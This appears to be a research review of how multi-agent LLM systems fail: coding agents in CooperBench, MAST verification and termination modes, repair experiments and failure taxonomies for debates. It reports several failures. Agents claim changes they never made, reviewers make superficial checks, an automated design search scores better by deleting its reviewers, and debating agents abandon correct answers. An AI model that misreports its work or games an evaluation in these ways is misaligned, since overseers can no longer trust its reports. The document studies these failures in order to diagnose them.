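These percentages follow from the paper's counts of solved tasks. The paper's text rounds the paired results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 25% and describes them as roughly half the solo rate. The small drop for the weakest model means little because it solved few tasks in either condition. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as more agents were added, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

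The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but GPT-5's final success rate was 27.9% both with and without it. Communication did reduce merge conflicts, especially when an agent shared a plan in its first message. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of those runs, compared with 51.5% of the others.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (how the code should behave). In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. One option controlled whether the function distinguished upper-case from lower-case letters, and the other reversed the order of the results. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers, but never confirmed the default setting for the first option. The second agent added both options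 to avoid a merge conflict but reported the wrong default, and the task failed.

The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The agents were told to avoid conflicts by naming exact files and line numbers, but were not told to agree on defaults or other behaviour. This looks like a specification problem, but the researchers found that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains.

### Symptoms and causes

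Khatua and colleagues developed a separate taxonomy for these runs. They read failed traces, grouped what they saw into ten symptoms and then had GPT-5 label all failed paired runs. For each run, GPT-5 had to name a main symptom, add any secondary ones and quote evidence. If the evidence was in the code but not in the conversation, GPT-5 had to treat the problem as an ordinary coding error.

| Symptom | Meaning | Example |
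|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents build the same thing and one version overwrites the other | An agent copied its partner's pattern for identifiers despite a warning, and the merge kept the faulty copy |
| Divergent architecture | The agents make incompatible design decisions | One agent rewrote a class, and the merge dropped functions that its partner had added there |
| Repetition | Status messages add little new information | An agent announced the same finished edit twice in different words |
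| Unresponsiveness | A direct question receives no answer | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent asserts a change or decision without evidence that its partner can check | An agent said a parameter was already in the code, but its partner could not see that copy |
| Broken commitment | An agent reports a promised change that is absent | An agent reported adding two parameters, but the merged code had only one |
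| Dependency access | Nobody warns of how the merged parts will depend on each other | The agents exchanged no messages, and the merged program failed on a circular import |
| Placeholder misuse | An agent does not use an agreed insertion point as planned | An agent marked a place for its partner's code, but the partner connected its code elsewhere |
| Parameter flow | An agent works from an outdated version of an interface | One agent changed a function to accept several files, while its partner's code still assumed one |
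| Timing dependency | The agents agree on an order of operations that does not survive the merge | The agents planned to correct an image's rotation before cropping it, but the merged code only cropped it |

Repetition accounts for 14.7% of the labels in the paper's frequency distribution and unverifiable claims for 4.3%. A claim is unverifiable if the partner had no way to check it, whether or not it was true, while a broken commitment means that the promised change was missing. The two can easily occur together, and an agent usually discovers a broken commitment only after the merge.

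To validate the labels, human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs using the same rules. They agreed with GPT-5 on 48 (96%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). This figure is raw agreement, not kappa, so it isn't corrected for chance. It is a good result for the labels overall, but the sample is too small to test the rare ones well. Unverifiable claims, for example, have a frequency of 4.3%, so a sample of 50 would contain about two.

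The researchers identified causes by hand, because a cause requires more interpretation than a symptom. They reviewed 50 failed runs and assigned them to three groups:

- **Expectation (42%, or 21 runs).** An agent explains what it is doing, but its partner works as if that code will not exist. In one run, both agents described their plans for the same file and the merge still failed because one of them did not take the other's code into account.
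- **Commitment (32%, or 16 runs).** An agent does not do what it promised. One agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later marked it as complete, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- **Communication (26%, or 13 runs).** The agents do not exchange the information or decisions they need, for example because one leaves a question unanswered.

With only 50 runs, the order of the three causes is uncertain. If the runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 29–56% for expectation and 16–40% for communication.

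Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training contributes to the expectation failures through what they call the trust paradox. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they cannot verify, but an agent in this benchmark has to trust its partner because it can't see the partner's copy of the code. Co-author Hao Zhu says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that models lack the coordination abilities needed for reliable teamwork because training does not teach them to use language for social purposes.

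Khatua and colleagues added a human comparison in the version they presented at a conference in October 2026. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three out of ten. Working on separate copies therefore does not by itself explain the agents' failures. This is evidence against a purely organisational account, although the developers may also have been better programmers.

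They addressed this last possibility by looking at tasks in which each agent could add its feature alone. Pairs of agents using the best models still failed about half the time. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these failures. If an agent that had solved a feature once would solve it again only 80% of the time, 36% of such pairs would fail without any coordination problem, which is still well below the observed failure rate.

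### Results with a newer model

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all the tasks. The project compared one agent with two kinds of team. In one, two agents shared their code through Git. In the other, a lead and a member also shared a task list and a notepad, and the lead combined their work.

| Organisation | Tasks solved | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
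| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and an unstructured pair was much smaller than the 20-point gap for GPT-5. It was only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the newer model, because the agents also had a different harness and could now see each other's code.

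The ten-point difference between the two kinds of team is better evidence for the organisational argument, since both used the same model. On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48 without the task list, and to 15 of 46 without the notepad. Removing a formal protocol for working together did not reduce success, and that version solved 62% of the full set.

Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of the unstructured runs, the agents copied from each other until both had identical changes, with only one feature's solution remaining. This never happened in the lead-and-member teams, because the lead had to produce a single combined version. The lead spent about two more minutes on this after the member had finished, so the better result also reflects extra work on integration. In 87% of these teams' failures, the combined program didn't run at all, and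 the evaluation could not execute a single test.

In *CooperAgents*, a set of smaller experiments from CooperBench (June 2026), GPT-5.5 agents worked in turn. The second agent started from the first agent's finished code, so it did not have to rely on a description of changes it couldn't see. Across 28 task pairs, agents working in turn never broke a feature that a single agent could add successfully. Agents that worked in parallel and merged their results broke such a feature in seven pairs.

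When agents worked in turn, the second agent still often broke the first agent's feature. CooperBench therefore had each agent leave a small test that later agents had to keep passing. On 14 closely connected pairs, the number solved rose from five to eight, and all three gains came from repairing this failure. Three changes in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in four. On another 14 pairs without this failure, the tests brought no gain (nine solved before, eight after).

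Most other changes to the design made no lasting difference. Extra reviewers, instructions to write tests first and a choice between two attempts all left success at around 50%. One combination solved six of ten pairs, but only eight of 20 in a larger trial. CooperBench attributes this plateau to the ability of the individual agent. A language model examined five of the failed pairs and attributed four of the failures to features the agents had left out or only half finished.

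## Failures of verification and termination

A multi-agent system delivers a half-finished feature when one agent leaves the work incomplete and no agent detects this before the run ends. MAST's third category, task verification, covers the failure to detect the problem and has three modes.

| Mode | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | The team ends a conversation or task before it has exchanged the necessary information or met its objectives | 6.2% |
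| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | The team does not check its result, or checks only part of it | 8.2% |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | The team checks something important but does so inadequately and misses an error | 9.1% |

Premature termination belongs in this category because a team that stops too early has not established whether its work is complete. Cemri and colleagues observed this in ChatDev, where an agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had addressed all the user's constraints.

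MAST lists failing to stop under system design, separately from stopping too early, but the same model can do both. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that investigates computer system outages. With the model Kimi-K2, the agent often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely. They recommend putting the stopping rule in the harness, so that the model does not decide alone when to finish.

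### Missing checks and wrong checks

To choose between the other two modes, an annotator has to find out what the team checked. If the trace contains no check of the property that turned out to be wrong, the label is no or incomplete verification. If an agent did check that property and still approved the error, the label is incorrect verification. Some invented variants of a run in which a team writes a chess program show the difference:

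| What the trace contains | Label |
|---|---|
| The programmer declares the game finished and nobody reviews it | FM-3.2 |
| A reviewer confirms that the code compiles but does not look at how the pieces move | FM-3.2 |
| A reviewer tests castling, misremembers the rule and approves an illegal move | FM-3.3 |
| The team stops after programming the pawns, although it planned to add the other pieces | FM-3.1 |

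The boundary is less clear in practice. Sebin and colleagues describe incorrect verification (FM-3.3) as checking that takes place but is done poorly. A reviewer who only compiles a chess program has also verified it poorly, so another annotator could reasonably choose FM-3.3 for the second variant.

That variant is close to a real ChatDev run. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game, and its agents produced a program that compiled and passed their review. But no agent ran the game or compared its behaviour with the rules of chess, and the user received a program that broke those rules and accepted badly formed moves. The reviewer did not need more information from the user, because the rules of chess are fixed and easy to find. It could have tried to move a rook diagonally and checked whether the program rejected the move.

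In an AG2 run, the assistant misread a word problem and took 20 fish to mean $20. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed the mistake, because the arithmetic followed correctly from the wrong reading. The assistant would have had to check its quantities against the wording of the question. No teammate had given it the false figure, so verification labels can't be used to count the cases in which one agent wrongly trusted another.

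### Why reviewers checked so little

Cemri and colleagues found that verifier agents made superficial checks even when their prompts told them to be thorough. The agents checked whether code compiled or still contained comments marking unfinished work.

ChatDev's testing process may partly explain this. Qian and colleagues describe a testing phase in which a reviewer reads the source code and a tester receives the error messages from running the program. A chess program that starts without crashing produces no error message, even if it allows illegal moves. Telling the tester to be thorough doesn't give it a list of legal moves or a way to play the game.

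Cemri and colleagues also caution against blaming the verifier for every failure just because it is the last agent that could have caught the error.

The evidence on how much incorrect verification matters is mixed. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure across their three models, and for Gemini-3-Flash they report a 52% increase in it from successful to failed runs. Yet they later list it among the failures from which a system can recover, because it also appears in successful runs. Both can be true if incorrect verification is common in all runs but more common in failed ones. In the small ChatDev comparison by Cemri and colleagues, however, the gap was only five percentage points.

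The label may also depend partly on the outcome. Suppose an agent makes the same careless check in two runs but gets the right answer in only one. An annotator who can see that the other run failed will more readily mark its check as incorrect. Incorrect verification would then be a good predictor of failure even if careless checks were equally common in successful runs.

### Adding verification to AG2

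Cemri and colleagues changed the designs of AG2 and ChatDev to see whether that would help. They tested AG2 on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with deliberate complications such as changed numbers or missing data. They ran each design six times with GPT-4 and six times with GPT-4o.

One redesign kept the original agents but gave them a prompt with a clearer structure and a section on verification. The other used three specialised agents: a problem solver that reasoned without tools, a coder that wrote and ran Python programs, and a verifier that reviewed the discussion. Only the verifier could end the conversation.

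The table gives all results, including those for ChatDev, as percentages of tasks solved. The AG2 figures are averages over six repetitions, shown with their variation.

| Design | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Improved prompt | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
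| New topology | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The new prompt raised AG2's accuracy by about five percentage points with both models, or ten more problems out of 200. The team with a separate verifier gained almost as much with GPT-4o but only 0.75 points with GPT-4, and Cemri and colleagues attribute the GPT-4 gain to chance (p = 0.4). Adding a verifier agent was no better than adding a few instructions to the prompt, and it was clearly worse with GPT-4.

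For GPT-4o, a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired results, compared both redesigns with the original and gave p = 0.03. With six pairs, the lowest two-sided p-value this test can give is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so the redesigned team most likely won in all six repetitions. This is good evidence that the gain is repeatable on these 200 problems, but weaker evidence that it extends to others, because every repetition used the same set.

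The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The new prompt also had a clearer structure and included instructions for problems that lacked necessary data. Some of the ten extra problems may have been unsolvable ones that the assistant answered by following those instructions. The three-agent team also differed from the original in more than its verifier.

### Changing ChatDev

ChatDev's improved prompt allowed only the higher-ranking agent to end a discussion, to stop the product officer from closing it too early. The prompt also told reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but in the new topology, work returned for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review. A limit on the number of rounds prevented endless loops.

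The main text of the MAST paper attributes the larger gain, 15.6 percentage points, to a step that verifies the task's high-level objective. The appendix describes the change as a new topology. Both descriptions could refer to the same change, since the new topology is a loop that ends with an approval. But the loop also gives the programmer more attempts at the code, which could raise the success rate even if the reviewers were no better at finding mistakes.

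The gains are also small in absolute terms:

| Design | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% | 13–42% |
| Improved prompt | 11 of 32 | 34.4% | 20–52% |
| New topology | 13 of 32 | 40.6% | 26–58% |

If the original and the new topology are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 32 + 0.406 × 0.594 / 32) = 0.116,

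or 11.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 15.6 points then runs from about −7 to +38, so the data are compatible with no improvement at all.

Both designs worked on the same 32 tasks, so a paired comparison is more suitable. At best, the new topology solved five tasks that the original failed and failed none that the original solved. Five changes in the same direction would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If it gained six tasks and lost one, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 12.5%. For the improved prompt, even three gains and no losses would give 25%. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the two redesigns solved about one and three more problems than the original.

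Cemri and colleagues regard these gains as insufficient and argue for deeper changes to the design. In a later tutorial, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a 53% improvement in a team of agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications, without changing the model. Guided by MAST labels, they replaced a redundant agent with one the team lacked and gave the agents memory. The result comes from a single worked example that combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

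### Optimising for fewer failure labels

MAST labels can also guide an automatic search for better designs. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues used OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly edits code and keeps the versions with the highest scores. They started with a MetaGPT-style team of a coder, a tester and a reviewer, and ran it on six programming tasks. The score was 1 / (1 + *n*), where *n* is the average number of failure modes per trace.

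The original team had 38 failures across the six tasks, which gives a score of 0.136. After 46 iterations, the score had risen to 0.50, or about one failure per trace. The search had narrowed the agents' roles, for example by telling the coder to write only code and not to plan, review or explain. It had also added a fourth agent, a verifier, which made three checks:

1. The program has valid syntax.
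2. The tests have valid syntax and include a test function or an assertion, a statement that a condition must hold.
3. The tests mention the name of at least one function in the program.

The verifier never runs the tests. The program from the bill-splitting example, which loses a cent on some bills, could pass all three checks, and so could the chess program. The search therefore produced another superficial reviewer, although a comment in the reviewer's code describes the checks as strong verification.

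When Cemri and colleagues also allowed the search to change the number of agents, it removed the tester and the reviewer and kept two coders. The score again reached about 0.5, because a team can't be labeled for poor review if it does no review. But the code performed worse in later tests. The researchers recommend making verification a requirement that the search cannot remove.

This result also affects comparisons between systems designed by people. A team with several reviewers has more opportunities to make a visible mistake while checking. A team may therefore have a high count of incorrect verification because it checks often, or a low count because it hardly checks.

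### Verifiers that gather evidence

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives a language-model verifier a better-defined job, which is to compare several finished runs of the same task and choose one. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five runs per task using three criteria. The selected runs succeeded on 79.4% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 did the work and on 71.2% when GPT-5.3-Codex did, both higher than the single-run scores in the comparison.

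The verifier was an older and weaker model than the agents it judged, so useful verification doesn't always require the strongest model. But the verifier only had to choose the best of five runs, which is easier than finding the mistake in one. If all five chess programs broke the rules, it could only choose the least faulty. The method also requires the agents to do the whole task five times.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that tests an agent's claims and keeps the evidence. It extracts the claims from a completed run, works out what must be true for each one to hold, carries out checks and reviews the results. Six language-model roles share this work, while ordinary software controls the order of the steps. The system returns its verdict with a record of the checks and a list of any open questions.

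On 445 Terminal-Bench runs, this system was more accurate than the strongest verifier of the earlier kind. Connecting it to a working agent raised the agent's success on three benchmarks. In one case, an agent's program passed the official evaluation despite violating a condition stated in the task, and the system saved a test that anyone could run to reproduce the violation. For the chess game, such a test would enter an illegal move that the program accepts.

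### Repairing a run or simply running it again

A failed run may succeed when rerun unchanged, because language models do not always produce the same output. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted repairs of failed runs with plain reruns to test whether diagnosis helps more than rerunning alone.

They gave 200 web tasks to AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI, a framework in which agents with set roles follow a fixed process. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. The researchers then tried to repair them as follows:

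1. Their software, SymTrace, records every response from a model or tool during the original run.
2. Fixed rules examine the steps in order for four kinds of symptom: a violated constraint, repeated or stalled work, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. A language model then confirms or rejects each suspected symptom.
3. At the first step that looks suspicious enough, SymTrace restarts the team and supplies the recorded responses up to that point. The agents therefore have the same history as before.
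4. SymTrace adds an instruction that names the symptom and the evidence for it. The agents then continue with live models and tools.

Replaying the history ensures that a lucky change in an earlier step isn't counted as a successful repair. For comparison, Luan and colleagues used the same replay but intervened at the last step or a random one, with only a general instruction to recheck the work. They also restarted the whole task up to three times, with or without advice.

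| Method | Attempts per failed run | Runs repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |

The targeted repair fixed almost three times as many runs as plain reruns, although it had only one attempt. It did best in all three systems, and its lead in each is unlikely to be due to chance. Repairs at random steps did poorly, so replay alone does not explain the success. However, the targeted and random repairs differed in both where they intervened and what they told the agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the location from that of the diagnosis.

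General advice did not help. The supposed critic was a fixed paragraph that told the team to verify its assumptions and correct unsupported claims. This condition, like the one that asked agents to reflect on their mistakes, included the earlier final answer but not the trace. The result fits the experience with ChatDev's reviewers, who were told to be thorough but not what to check. It isn't evidence against a critic that reads the whole trace.

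A system that completes a task once can also fail when the run is repeated. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times under the same conditions. Of the 162 repetitions, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed repetition. With this much variation, a redesign that solves a few more tasks in one round of testing may have done so by chance.

An accepted answer does not prove that a rerun has fixed the problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the original team nor the reruns could extract the weather data from the web pages. But a plain rerun answered 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. The reruns with advice reported that they could not determine the rate and were scored as failures.

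The four symptoms come from MAST modes in system design and inter-agent misalignment, and none comes from its verification category. But the repair system still catches some missing checks, because its rules for a mismatch between plan, action and outcome also flag agents that announce completion after a failed action or answer without the tool results they need.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with the agents. In one published example, the harness left a placeholder instead of a shopping site's address, so the agents could not open the site and no rerun could have retrieved the right data. The rerun prompts also called for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from looking for that evidence. Both problems could make plain reruns look less effective than they would be in a working environment.

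Luan and colleagues tested the targeted repair only on runs they already knew had failed. The method flagged a suspicious step for intervention in all 536 runs. A developer who doesn't know which runs have failed would also need to know how often the method interrupts successful runs and whether those runs still succeed afterwards.

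## Failures that arise in discussion between agents

All the agents in a debate group work on the same problem, so their characteristic failures come from the way they influence each other's answers. In the first round, each agent answers alone. The agents then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers until they agree or reach a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote or a moderator decides.

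In a hypothetical example, three agents debate how many days February had in 1900. Two answer 29, because 1900 is divisible by four. The third correctly answers 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In the second round, the third agent sees that the other two disagree and changes its answer to 29. All three now agree, so the debate ends with the wrong answer. The discussion could have corrected the majority's mistake, but it produced the same answer that a vote after the first round would have.

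### Debate compared with a simple vote

A debate group can beat a single model just because it collects several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates this effect from that of discussion by comparing debates among five agents with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 62% for a single agent, 72% for the vote and 70% for the best form of debate. With Qwen2.5 7B, the vote also led, 77% to 74%, but only because of an arithmetic benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%.

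Choi and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of debate, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. In the model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees an agent give that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five will give the right answer and two the wrong one. This raises the weights to 6 and 4, so the chance of answering correctly is still 60%. A particular group can shift toward either answer by chance, but these shifts cancel out over many debates.

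The proof assumes that agents only count answers. In the February example, giving the rule about century years would have no more influence than giving only the answer 28. Discussion can therefore help only if agents respond to reasons or evidence, and the failure studies examine how often they fail to do so.

### The taxonomy of failed debates

Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates on eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require facts from several documents. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the taxonomy describes the 3,211 wrong debates that lasted more than one round. The agents were open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion.

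The researchers chose six parent categories in advance and built the rest of the taxonomy largely automatically. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight short tags with evidence. It then assigned the tags to the parent categories and suggested narrower labels. Software grouped the tags that did not fit, and a second model decided whether each group needed a new label. The same method was used to split labels with more than 600 entries, and the researchers removed redundant labels by hand.

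| Parent category | What goes wrong | Share of failed runs | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group doesn't repair an error or keep a better answer | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus and decision | The group agrees or decides in a flawed way | 83.4% | 27.5% |
| Coordination | Roles, moderator or procedure cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Tool and evidence use | Agents miss, misread or invent evidence | 44.5% | 11.3% |
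| Reasoning and task understanding | An agent misreads the task or reasons badly | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | Agents don't share or challenge each other's reasoning | 14.2% | 3.2% |

The label shares follow from the paper's 15,087 label assignments, an average of 4.7 per debate.

The paper gives conflicting counts of its narrower labels. The main text gives 24 on the second level and 11 on the third, an appendix gives 11 and 26, and the full list of definitions contains 26 and 11. The list is almost certainly right, because one of the paper's quality checks covers 43 categories, which equals 6 + 26 + 11.

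Three annotators checked the taxonomy on 200 failed debates. They first described the errors without seeing the categories, and 93.4% of these errors matched one of the narrower labels. They then applied the taxonomy, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for narrower labels.

The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the humans' reconciled labels on micro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall over all labels. The first score is less impressive given how common some categories are. If each category were as common in the human labels as in the published ones, a program that assigned the same five parent categories (all except communication) to every debate would score about 0.77.

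Pitre and colleagues describe their taxonomy as the first, to their knowledge, to centre on communication in debates, but *Stay Focused* (2025) had already listed nine reasons why debates get worse as they continue. For that list, language models proposed reasons why 200 debates had got worse, and the researchers condensed these into nine by hand. Human annotators then labelled 170 examples, but only one person labelled each, so their agreement is unknown.

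### Early agreement and failed recovery

The most common narrower labels are persistent wrong framing after correction (62.1% of failed debates) and premature consensus (59.6%). Persistent wrong framing means agents keep their original interpretation after a correction or competing interpretation appears. Premature consensus means they agree too early or follow the majority without checking the answer independently. The February debate would receive both labels, since its agents saw the rule about century years and still agreed on 29.

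Sycophancy has its own label, but it appears in only one of the 3,211 debates. Most cases of deference were probably labeled instead as the most common subtype of premature consensus, which covers agents that agree because others agree and appears in 1,053 debates.

The 94.9% figure for recovery failures mostly reflects the choice of sample, which contains only debates that had at least a second round and still ended wrongly. Almost any such debate has failed to repair an error, whatever caused it. The figure therefore isn't evidence that better correction procedures could have corrected 95% of these debates.

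New errors were most frequent in round 2, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors were more common in round 1, consensus errors increased in round 2, and recovery failures made up a larger share of errors in later rounds. This order is partly inevitable, because agents can't follow a majority before they see other answers, or fail to correct an error before one occurs. But the peak in round 2 suggests that many failures involve more than a bad first answer.

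Debates that ended after one round were correct about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Agents tend to agree immediately on easy questions, so this gap doesn't show that discussion made answers worse. The agents' confidence was not a useful warning of a wrong answer. On a 0–100 scale, it rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended wrongly and by 5.5 points during those that ended correctly. By the last round, it averaged 89 when the final answer was wrong and 93 when it was correct.

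### Correct minorities

Pitre and colleagues compared the majority's first answer with the group's final one. Their percentages refer to all debates, including successful ones:

| First majority | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

In 13.5% of debates, a correct minority was suppressed, meaning that at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer but the group ended with a wrong one, as in the February example. In another 5.8%, a correct minority prevailed, meaning that the group ended with the right answer. Correct minorities thus prevailed in about 30% of the debates that had one. They did worse in larger groups. With three agents, they prevailed in 7.9% of debates and were suppressed in 11.4%, while with seven agents they prevailed in 2.5% and were suppressed in 17.7%.

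Despite this, the final answer was right in 55.8% of debates, compared with 38.7% for the first majority. Some of this gain may come from incomplete first answers, since 46% of debates contained at least one response of "unknown" or no answer. The results for medical questions look especially odd because 56% of those debates went from a wrong first majority to a correct answer, yet a correct minority prevailed in only 0.4%. Ethics was the only dataset where discussion did more harm than good, changing the answer from right to wrong in 12.3% of debates and from wrong to right in 3.3%.

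Most failed debates probably had no correct minority to suppress. Of all debates, 44.2% ended in a wrong answer and 13.5% involved a suppressed correct minority, which is less than a third of the failures. A smaller manual study is consistent with this. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer had appeared but was not selected as the final answer. In the remaining 18, either correct agents gave in to a wrong group or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems.

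Agents that start out disagreeing can also converge on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by round 3 they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). A rule that stops a debate as soon as everyone agrees would accept all of these answers.

Groups need a way to recognise which minority answers are right, such as checking the rule that the third agent gave for century years. Giving every minority answer more weight would not solve the problem. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 686 questions on which three agents split two to one. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of cases, so a group that always followed it would be wrong about three times out of four.

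### Comparison with successful debates

Pitre and colleagues compared 2,277 failed debates with the 500 successful ones mentioned earlier to find out which errors distinguish failures from successes. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained an error. Both groups came from the six non-programming datasets, and the researchers weighted the failed debates to match the mix of datasets in the successful group.

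| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tool and evidence use | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Premature consensus | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because the model labelled the two groups under different instructions. For successful debates, it was not told the outcome and listed any errors it could support with a quotation. For failed debates, it was told that the debate had failed and asked to explain why, which makes it more likely to describe agreement as premature.

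A second set of labels in the same paper supports this concern. Another experiment used 152 questions, with one correct and one incorrect debate on each. A model labelled all 304 debates without being told which were correct. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The definition was slightly stricter and the labelling model was different, but the large gap between 0.20 and 0.71 had disappeared. Agents may therefore often agree without checking, and this may do harm only when the answer they agree on is wrong.

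Matching the questions may also have removed a difference in difficulty. Agents that follow the majority will usually be right on an easy question and wrong on a hard one, even if they behave the same way on both. The gap for persistent wrong framing has another problem, because a group that ends with the correct answer has usually abandoned any wrong framing by then.

The researchers used the 304 debates to train a program that warns of an error one round before it begins. It uses only changes in the agents' answers and confidence, not their messages. For premature consensus, the program was right in 66% of debates, while never warning would have been right in 56%. Premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended in a correct answer as in those that ended in a wrong one, so even a perfect warning would not identify the debates heading for a wrong answer.

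### Which errors follow each other

Pitre and colleagues also examined whether one error makes another more likely later in the same debate. They measure this as lift, which is how often the later error occurs after the earlier one, divided by how often it occurs from the same round onwards in debates without the earlier error. A lift of 1 means no association.

A sequence of errors can have a high lift and still be rare. For example, among debates where agents reached premature consensus, 5.4% later had weak evidence go unchallenged. The lift was 1.87, meaning that this was nearly twice the comparison rate of about 2.9% (5.4% / 1.87).

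Premature consensus followed in 70.7% of debates where an agent ignored a tool result, compared with about 52% of debates overall, a lift of only 1.37. Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing often appeared together, but the lift between them was close to 1, so neither tended to come first. These figures don't establish a cause, since a hard question could produce both errors.

The paper also uses "lift" for a simpler ratio that doesn't account for the order of events. For example, calculation errors have a lift of 9.55 in the finance dataset because they occurred in 25.9% of failed debates there and 2.7% elsewhere.

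### What changed the failure rate

Giving agents evidence produced the clearest improvement. Pitre and colleagues compared the same questions with and without retrieval, using HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. Retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 44 percentage points for the reduction. Consensus errors became less common overall but made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

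Changing the group itself helped much less. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed correct minorities or failed to recover after an agent answered "unknown". Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the overall failure rate.

Explicit roles had no detectable effect either. On HotpotQA, three agents with roles answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for three agents that saw only the question. This was probably because one of the roles was an evidence reader with access to the supporting text, and longer discussion can't supply facts that none of the agents have.

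### Agents that abandon correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) looked more closely at how individual agents change their answers. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and had each group debate for two rounds. They used 100 questions each from tests of common sense (CommonSenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with five repetitions.

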